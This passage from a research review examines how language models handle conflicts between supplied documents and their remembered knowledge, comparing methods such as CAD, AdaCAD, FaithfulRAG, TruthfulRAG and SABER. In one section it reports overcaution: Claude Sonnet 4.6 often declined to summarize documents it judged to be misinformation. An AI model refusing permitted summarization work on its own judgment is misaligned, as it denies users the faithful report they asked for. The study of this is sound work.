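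Part of the benefit of reasoning came from extra computation. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy still rose when its reasoning was replaced with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. The content of the reasoning also mattered. The model often listed related facts before answering, and giving it a short list of those facts with reasoning switched off recovered most of the gain. False facts in the reasoning made a wrong answer more likely.

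Better recall helps when a document omits something, but it could hurt when the remembered fact is out of date or when the task is to report what the text says. In Bi, Liu and colleagues' experiment, written reasoning slightly helped the unmodified 7B model follow the altered facts but made the TruthX version worse at this.

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, found a larger effect in summaries. They wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for one claim, which the model would agree with in one version and reject in the other. Without written reasoning, Llama 3.1 70B faithfully summarized 69.6% of the documents whose claim it would reject. With written reasoning, it faithfully summarized 54.3% of them, and the gap between the two kinds of document grew from 26.1 to 40.7 percentage points.

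Easier recall may not be the main reason. Zahraei and colleagues classified the reasoning of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found that it most often argued that the document was misinformation and then declined to report what it said. The model was assessing the document's credibility when it should have been summarizing it. Many of the documents concerned health misinformation or social bias, topics on which developers train models to intervene. In Llama's smaller 8B version, the gap without written reasoning was only 7.2 points.

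The conflict nearly disappears in some other tasks. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models by giving them lists of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects and asking for sentences that expressed them. False facts lowered the faithfulness score by only 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 5. The models often failed to recognize the facts as false, but that doesn't fully explain the small drop, because mid-sized models scored 4.80 on facts they had themselves classified as false and 4.72 on those they had classified as true. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that the effect of a conflict depends on the task.

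The size of the measured effect also depended on the grader. Kochelka and colleagues used Kimi K3 as their main judge because it agreed well with human graders. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, which agreed less well, the loss on false facts would have been more than three times as large.

### Two older debates about faithfulness

Researchers on automatic summarization had a similar argument years earlier. An *extractive* summary copies sentences or phrases from the article, while an *abstractive* one uses new wording. *FEQA* (2020) reports that factual errors become more frequent as summaries become more abstractive. "Faithful" here means that the article supports the summary, which is close to context faithfulness. In summarization, faithfulness competes with original wording rather than with factual accuracy.

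Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, asked whether methods that made summaries more faithful had improved the models or just made them copy more. They sorted training examples into four groups by how much the summaries copied, and trained a model on each group. For news headlines, the model that copied least took 50% of its words from the article, and human graders found 72% of its headlines faithful. For the model that copied most, those figures were 87% and 89%. The four models show how much faithfulness a developer can get from copying alone.

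One existing method had raised faithfulness from the standard model's 83.3% to 87.2%, but its headlines also copied more from the source text. A model trained only to copy that much would have scored about the same, so its gain came from the extra copying. Ladhak and colleagues then trained a selector to pick, from four models' headlines, the most original one that still seemed faithful. One version scored 86.0% while copying less than the standard model. When human graders made the selection, 98% of the headlines were faithful, and they still copied less. Each model alone had to trade originality for faithfulness, but better selection among their headlines could avoid much of that trade-off.

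The same kind of comparison would be useful for knowledge conflicts. A new decoding rule may follow documents more often than ordinary decoding, but so does a stronger setting of CAD. The rule is an improvement only if it gives more correct answers than CAD when both give remembered answers equally often.

In the debate about a model's *stated reasoning*, "faithfulness" has its other meaning, that the reasoning reflects what determined the answer. Suppose the hoax page names Klingbeil, but a model writes "The page is wrong, so I will rely on what I know" and answers "Merz". Its answer is unfaithful to the page, but its stated reasoning may be faithful. If it instead answers "Klingbeil" and writes that it remembered the name, its answer may be faithful to the page while its stated reasoning is not.

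The term "faithfulness" can be confusing because it doesn't always refer to following a document. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish "contextual" from "parametric" faithfulness, but use both terms to describe a model's stated reasoning. They test contextual faithfulness by altering the written reasoning, or by comparing which parts of the prompt influence the reasoning with which parts influence the answer. They test parametric faithfulness by making the model unlearn the knowledge behind a step and checking whether its answer changes.

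Sun, Wang and colleagues trained three small models to give more faithful reasoning. Accuracy on school science questions rose by an average of 6 to 8 points, depending on the training method, and accuracy on logic puzzles hardly changed. These results don't show that following documents does no harm, because the training rewarded faithful reasoning rather than following documents.

Parametric knowledge matters in both debates. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that a model depends more on its written reasoning when it knows less about the relevant fact, because it can't just recall the answer. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) combines the two questions by giving models documents that contradict what they know and checking, among other things, whether the reasoning changes when the answer does. A model could write nearly the same justification for "Merz" as for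 "Klingbeil", and an operator who read it would learn little about why the model had followed or rejected the document.

### Which tensions are unavoidable?

When a document is wrong and the model may give only one answer, the answer cannot be both faithful to the document and accurate. A longer answer can be both, by saying that the document names Klingbeil as chancellor but that the chancellor is Merz. Zahraei and colleagues count a summary as faithful if it reports the source's claim and adds a separate disclaimer. Gemma 3 12B often did this on sensitive subjects, until it was given a prompt that was meant to make it more faithful and included an instruction not to add any knowledge or opinion. Its rate of faithful summaries on those subjects then fell by 26 points.

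Some errors are also unavoidable when the model can't tell which source is right. A model that doubts documents more readily will accept fewer bad ones but reject more good ones. Better judgment can reduce both kinds of error. *TrustMargin* (2026) describes a rule that decides case by case whether a retrieved document should override the model's own answer. The rule did better than always using either source in all six combinations of model and question set, though a perfect choice between the two answers would have scored far higher than either source alone.

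Training can create a tension between faithfulness and accuracy that the task does not require. Zahraei and colleagues found that the gap between agreeable and disagreeable documents grew from 4.2 to 31.2 points when one 70B model went through direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of replies. When they repeated that stage on a smaller model and rewarded faithful summaries of the disagreeable documents, the gap fell from 21.6 points to 10.7. Other training may have other effects, since *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) finds that training after the initial stage shifts the balance between memory and context in different directions for different model families.

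The clearest evidence that a trade-off in ability is avoidable comes from a variation on Xu and colleagues' distillation experiment, in which they showed the teacher, but not the student, which passage in each paper settled the question. The student's accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.6% on the original papers and from 44.5% to 52.6% on the edited ones. Bypass fell from 20.1% to 14.8%, so the student also became more responsive to the evidence. The method needs training documents with the decisive passage already marked, which most developers do not have.

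## Can a model follow the text while still using what it knows?

Zhang and colleagues argue that suppressing a model's knowledge causes it to misread the text. Their alternative, FaithfulRAG, uses that knowledge to find the passages that settle a question, so nobody has to mark them beforehand.

### How FaithfulRAG works

Their worked example is a school science question from FaithEval. An astronomer sees a planet rotate faster after a meteorite impact, and the model must choose the most likely effect of the faster rotation. The true answer is that the planet's days get shorter. The document describes invented research on a planet called Tranus-4 that supports a false answer, that gravity gets stronger. The test counts this false answer as correct.

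Llama 3.1 8B first receives only the question and lists the knowledge needed to answer it, such as the conservation of angular momentum. It then writes a background text of about 100 words and breaks it into single facts, such as that an impact can speed up a planet's rotation. A separate program cuts the document into short chunks and keeps the five closest in meaning to these facts. In the example, one chunk links rotation speed to gravitational strength.

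The model then drafts an answer from the chunks and checks whether they are enough. If they aren't, it adds material from the full document and answers again. Here the chunks were enough, and the model answered that gravity would become stronger.

The example from Zhang and colleagues doesn't show the model reconciling its knowledge with the document, although they describe this process that way. None of the model's facts concerned gravity or the length of a day, and the model reported no conflicting information in its final check. The last prompt includes the chunks and the document but not the model's own facts, so those facts served only as search terms. Knowledge that helps a model find a passage doesn't necessarily help the model judge or understand it.

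### Higher scores, but not fewer misreadings everywhere

The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in percent. The middle column shows the best result on each set from the five prompts and decoding rules compared earlier.

| | Ordinary | Best suppression method | FaithfulRAG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FaithEval | 63.3 | 68.1 (Bob prompt) | 79.8 |
| RealtimeQA (recent news) | 67.3 | 76.9 (attributed prompt) | 81.4 |
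| MuSiQue, altered | 67.8 | 72.6 (CAD) | 79.9 |
| SQuAD, altered | 69.5 | 73.4 (Bob prompt) | 86.3 |
| MuSiQue, unaltered | 84.0 | 83.3 (COIECD) | 85.3 |
| SQuAD, unaltered | 95.2 | 96.0 (Bob prompt) | 96.6 |

The lead was smaller with Qwen2.5 7B. On altered MuSiQue, that model scored 78.0% with FaithfulRAG and 78.7% with the much simpler attributed prompt.

FaithfulRAG reduced Llama's overconfidence errors by an average of 6.8 points, about as much as the suppression methods did. Zhang and colleagues also report an average fall of 1.6 points in incorrect-match errors, which combines a fall from 7.1% to 3.1% on SQuAD with a rise from 5.2% to 6.0% on the multi-step MuSiQue questions.

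On MuSiQue, choosing the method with the lower memorization ratio would have meant choosing the less accurate one. COIECD's ratio was 9.2% and FaithfulRAG's was 11.8%, but FaithfulRAG's accuracy was nine points higher.

### Does this success show that suppression does harm?

FaithfulRAG beat the ordinary model by 12 points on altered MuSiQue and 17 points on altered SQuAD. The ordinary model doesn't suppress its knowledge either, so something else in FaithfulRAG must account for those gains. That may also explain its lead over the suppression methods.

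FaithfulRAG's gain may come from extra work, since it prompts the model four times per question instead of once and asks for written reasoning. Written reasoning alone doesn't explain the gain. Plain chain of thought, where the model just reasons step by step, averaged 64.8% on the four conflict sets, compared with 81.9% for FaithfulRAG and 67.0% for the ordinary model. Most of the drop from the ordinary model was on MuSiQue, where accuracy fell to 52.7%. FaithfulRAG without chain of thought still averaged 79.8%. But neither test kept the number of calls constant, so the extra calls could still explain the gain.

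The largest loss in the ablations came from removing the stage that drafts and checks an answer. When Zhang and colleagues simply placed the chunks before the document, the average fell to 59.8%, seven points below the ordinary model, which had the same document without the chunks. Repeating a few of the document's sentences shouldn't lower the score that much, so something else may have changed. The printed prompt for FaithfulRAG's last step includes a worked example and a list of possible answers, and the printed prompts for the ablations include neither. A list of options rules out some misreadings, because a wrong name from the document may not be on it.

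Removing the list of required knowledge lowered the score by only 1.1 points, and removing the background text lowered it by 1.9. Every variant used at least some of the model's facts to choose the chunks.

A better control would give every version the same options, examples and number of calls. One version would choose chunks that resemble the model's facts, and another would choose chunks that resemble the question. If both did equally well, the benefit would not come from the model's knowledge. Adding CAD or the Bob prompt to both versions would then show the effect of suppression alone. As in any test of suppression, the documents should be accurate and contradict the model, and researchers should compare the answers question by question.

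### Pushing harder only where the sources differ

A simpler alternative keeps CAD but changes its strength at every word. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *AdaCAD*, set the strength to the *Jensen-Shannon divergence* between the model's predictions with the document, $p_c$, and without it, $p_0$:

$$a = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum p_c \log_2 \frac{p_c}{m} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum p_0 \log_2 \frac{p_0}{m}, \qquad m = \frac{p_c + p_0}{2}$$

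The sums run over all candidate words. The result is 0 when the two sets of predictions are identical and 1 when they have no word in common.

In the invented example where the model first prefers "Merz" to "Klingbeil", CAD produced a misreading once $a$ exceeded 0.5. If those were the only candidates, AdaCAD would set $a$ to about 0.07 and keep the right answer. With the outdated "Scholz" as a third candidate, the right answer required an $a$ between 0.2 and 0.5. AdaCAD would set it to about 0.18, so the model would still answer "Scholz". AdaCAD avoids most of CAD's harm by using a smaller $a$, but this also loses some of the benefit.

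Llama 3 70B's accuracy shows the same pattern. For the set without conflict, Wang and colleagues put the model's own answers into the passages.

| | Conflict (%) | No conflict (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary decoding | 51.6 | 88.2 |
| CAD | 79.6 | 64.0 |
| COIECD | 50.8 | 83.6 |
| AdaCAD | 62.8 | 86.4 |

They also tested reasoning with TabMWP, a set of math problems about tables. CAD cut Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 52.2% to 26.6%, while AdaCAD scored 53.0%. But CAD cut accuracy on TriviaQA just as steeply, from 85.7% to 40.2%, so the TabMWP result isn't clear evidence of damaged reasoning. The cause may be badly formed answers, as in Jiang and colleagues' tests. For example, when asked how many steps the CN Tower has, Llama 3 70B with CAD described two people who had climbed them.

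AdaCAD needs no training and takes about as much compute to run as CAD. Swapping $p_c$ and $p_0$ in its formula gives the same result, and *Don't Pick a Winner* found that AdaCAD's adjustment was equally strong whether the model's own answer was right or wrong. The paper argues that a method needs separate evidence about each source and an estimate of how often the documents are right.

### Turning the document into a graph

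*TruthfulRAG* (Liu, Shang and Zhang, 2026) uses a model's knowledge to find where a document contradicts that knowledge. The model first rewrites the document as a *knowledge graph*, a network of short statements such as "Merz – succeeded – Scholz". Software then picks out chains of statements, or paths, that relate to the question.

The next step measures how each path affects the model's uncertainty about its answer. The measure is entropy, $H$, which is 0 bits when the model is certain and 1 bit when it is evenly split between two words. The method keeps a path only if

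$$H_{\text{with path}} - H_{\text{without}} > \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the researchers choose. The model then answers from the paths that remain. Suppose it is 95% sure of "Scholz" and a path about Merz leaves it evenly split. Entropy rises from 0.29 to 1 bit, a sign of conflict. But if the model starts out evenly split and the path makes it 95% sure of "Merz", entropy falls by the same amount, and the filter discards the path that settled the question.

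The thresholds are also puzzling. For Qwen2.5 7B, $\tau$ was 3 bits, but the entropy over ten candidate words can be at most about 3.3 bits. As described, the filter would keep only paths that took the model from a confident prediction to a nearly uniform distribution over the candidates.

TruthfulRAG nevertheless raised GPT-4o mini's average on the four conflict sets from 68.6% to 78.8%, compared with 76.5% for FaithfulRAG. On unaltered documents, accuracy rose from 89.9% to 93.2% on MuSiQue and from 97.9% to 98.3% on SQuAD. Removing the filter lowered the conflict average by only 1.4 points, so most of the gain doesn't depend on detecting conflicts with the model's knowledge and may come from presenting the document more clearly.

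The method takes more computation than a plain prompt, because the model has to extract statements from each part of the document and then test up to ten paths. It also settles conflicts in the document's favor, so a path from a hoax page would pass the filter for the same reason as one from an accurate article.

### Setting out every answer before choosing

A model can also write down the competing answers before choosing one. In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) have the model list every plausible answer and explain the evidence for each, then choose among them in a second stage.

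The conflicts in this study are between a text and a knowledge graph, so neither source is the model's memory. False statements in the graph cut GPT-5.1's score, which measures overlap with the accepted answers, from 90.2% to 46.7%, while false text cut it to 68.5%. Models asked for a direct answer tended to follow the graph, and step-by-step reasoning could shift them toward the text. On questions that needed both sources and had a misleading graph, the two-stage method raised GPT-4o's score by a fifth over a prompt that warned of conflicts. The same method could treat the model's remembered answer as one more candidate, and an operator could show users all the candidates instead of only the final choice.

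### Learning which source to trust

*Trust or Abstain?* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the language model unchanged and trains two small predictors to judge its answers. The method, SABER, has the model reason about each question three times from memory and three times from the document, and then reread each piece of reasoning. One predictor uses the model's internal activity to estimate how likely the answer from memory is to be right, and the other does the same for the answer from the document. SABER returns the answer with the higher estimate, or no answer if both estimates are low.

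They compared it with CR-DPO, a version of Huang, Chen and colleagues' approach that fine-tunes the model itself to judge the two sources. The first three columns give Llama 3.1 8B's percent accuracy on all questions. The last two give its accuracy on questions where only the document-based answer was right and on questions where only the memory-based answer was right, in that order.

| | Ordinary | CR-DPO | SABER | CR-DPO, document / memory | SABER, document / memory |
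| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConflictBank | 69.4 | 52.3 | 80.2 | 50.3 / 85.8 | 97.0 / 88.1 |
| ConFiQA | 57.0 | 47.9 | 58.4 | 60.1 / 77.1 | 92.8 / 72.2 |
| ConflictQA | 46.8 | 53.8 | 53.5 | 94.9 / 81.6 | 97.0 / 85.0 |
| TriviaQA | 57.1 | 84.2 | 85.2 | 95.8 / 88.7 | 66.7 / 98.6 |
| Natural Questions | 46.7 | 61.2 | 52.1 | 79.4 / 73.5 | 73.0 / 65.3 |

SABER usually picked the right answer when one was available. When allowed to decline, it answered 65.0% of the questions and got 16.2% of those wrong. The ordinary model, given the document and also allowed to decline, answered 72.9% and got 36.4% of those wrong. SABER therefore gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones overall.

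However, SABER can only choose between answers the model has already produced. If the model misreads an accurate article and its memory is out of date, SABER can decline to answer but can't correct the reading. Zhu and colleagues also trained the predictors on the same five collections they used for testing, so the predictors may have learned how the false documents in those collections were made and how often the documents are wrong. An operator with different documents might need to retrain them.

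*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from a team that overlaps with FaithfulRAG's, also probes the model's internal activity and reports gains in accuracy and faithfulness. *TrustMargin* describes a check that takes less compute, since it needs no training and generates only the two answers it compares. It tests whether the document's answer is plausible given what the model has memorised, and it lowers the score of an answer that would stand out in the passage whatever the question. The second test is meant to catch errors like "Klingbeil", a name that is prominent in the text but answers a different question.

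Reinforcement learning can build the choice into the model itself. The usual approach has the model write several answers with the document in the prompt, and then makes the better ones more likely. This fails if a hoax page leads the model to answer "Klingbeil" every time, because there is no better answer to reinforce. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) adds answers that the model wrote without the document. It scores both groups together as if the model had written all of them with the document in front of it:

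$$A = \frac{R - \text{mean of all } R}{\text{standard deviation of all } R}$$

Here $R$ is 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one, and training makes answers with a positive $A$ more likely. Suppose all four answers written with the hoax page are wrong, and three of the four from memory are correctly "Merz". The mean $R$ of the eight answers is 0.375, so each "Merz" gets an $A$ of about 1.3 and each wrong answer about −0.8. Training then makes the model more likely to answer "Merz" even with the hoax page in the prompt. If the page is accurate and the memory outdated, the same formula gives a higher $A$ to answers that follow the page. Because documents are usually helpful in training, the method also reduces the penalty on wrong answers from memory, so that the model doesn't stop using its memory altogether.

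On ConFiQA questions whose documents contain several false facts, the trained model gave the true answer 37.3% of the time. The rate was 8.1% with an ordinary prompt, 25.8% without a document, and 19.7% after reinforcement learning that used only answers written with the document. Accuracy did not fall when the documents were correct. Many operators could easily change a prompt but could not run this training, which used eight H100 data-center chips.

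These gains are in factual accuracy, and a model trained this way might refuse to report the contents of a false document when a user wants them. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, proposes a test that would detect this. The test repeats a question with a true update, a plausible false update, too little evidence, and an instruction to answer according to an invented document. Researchers would count how often the model changes its answer when it should and how often when it shouldn't. A model that had merely become easier or harder to persuade would do badly on one of these counts.

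It is also unclear which beliefs a trained model will keep. Jeripity Venkata found that models gave up well-known facts less readily than obscure ones. But *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), which compares the same model before and after reinforcement learning, reports that the model gave up rules more easily in the face of contrary evidence if it had seen them more often in training.

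When neither the supplied text nor the model's memory is reliable, consulting a third source may help more than choosing better between the two. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) gave models corrupted notes and an archive they could search. The original model answered 9 questions correctly, and two trained versions answered 13 and 12. Every correct answer came after the model had searched the archive.
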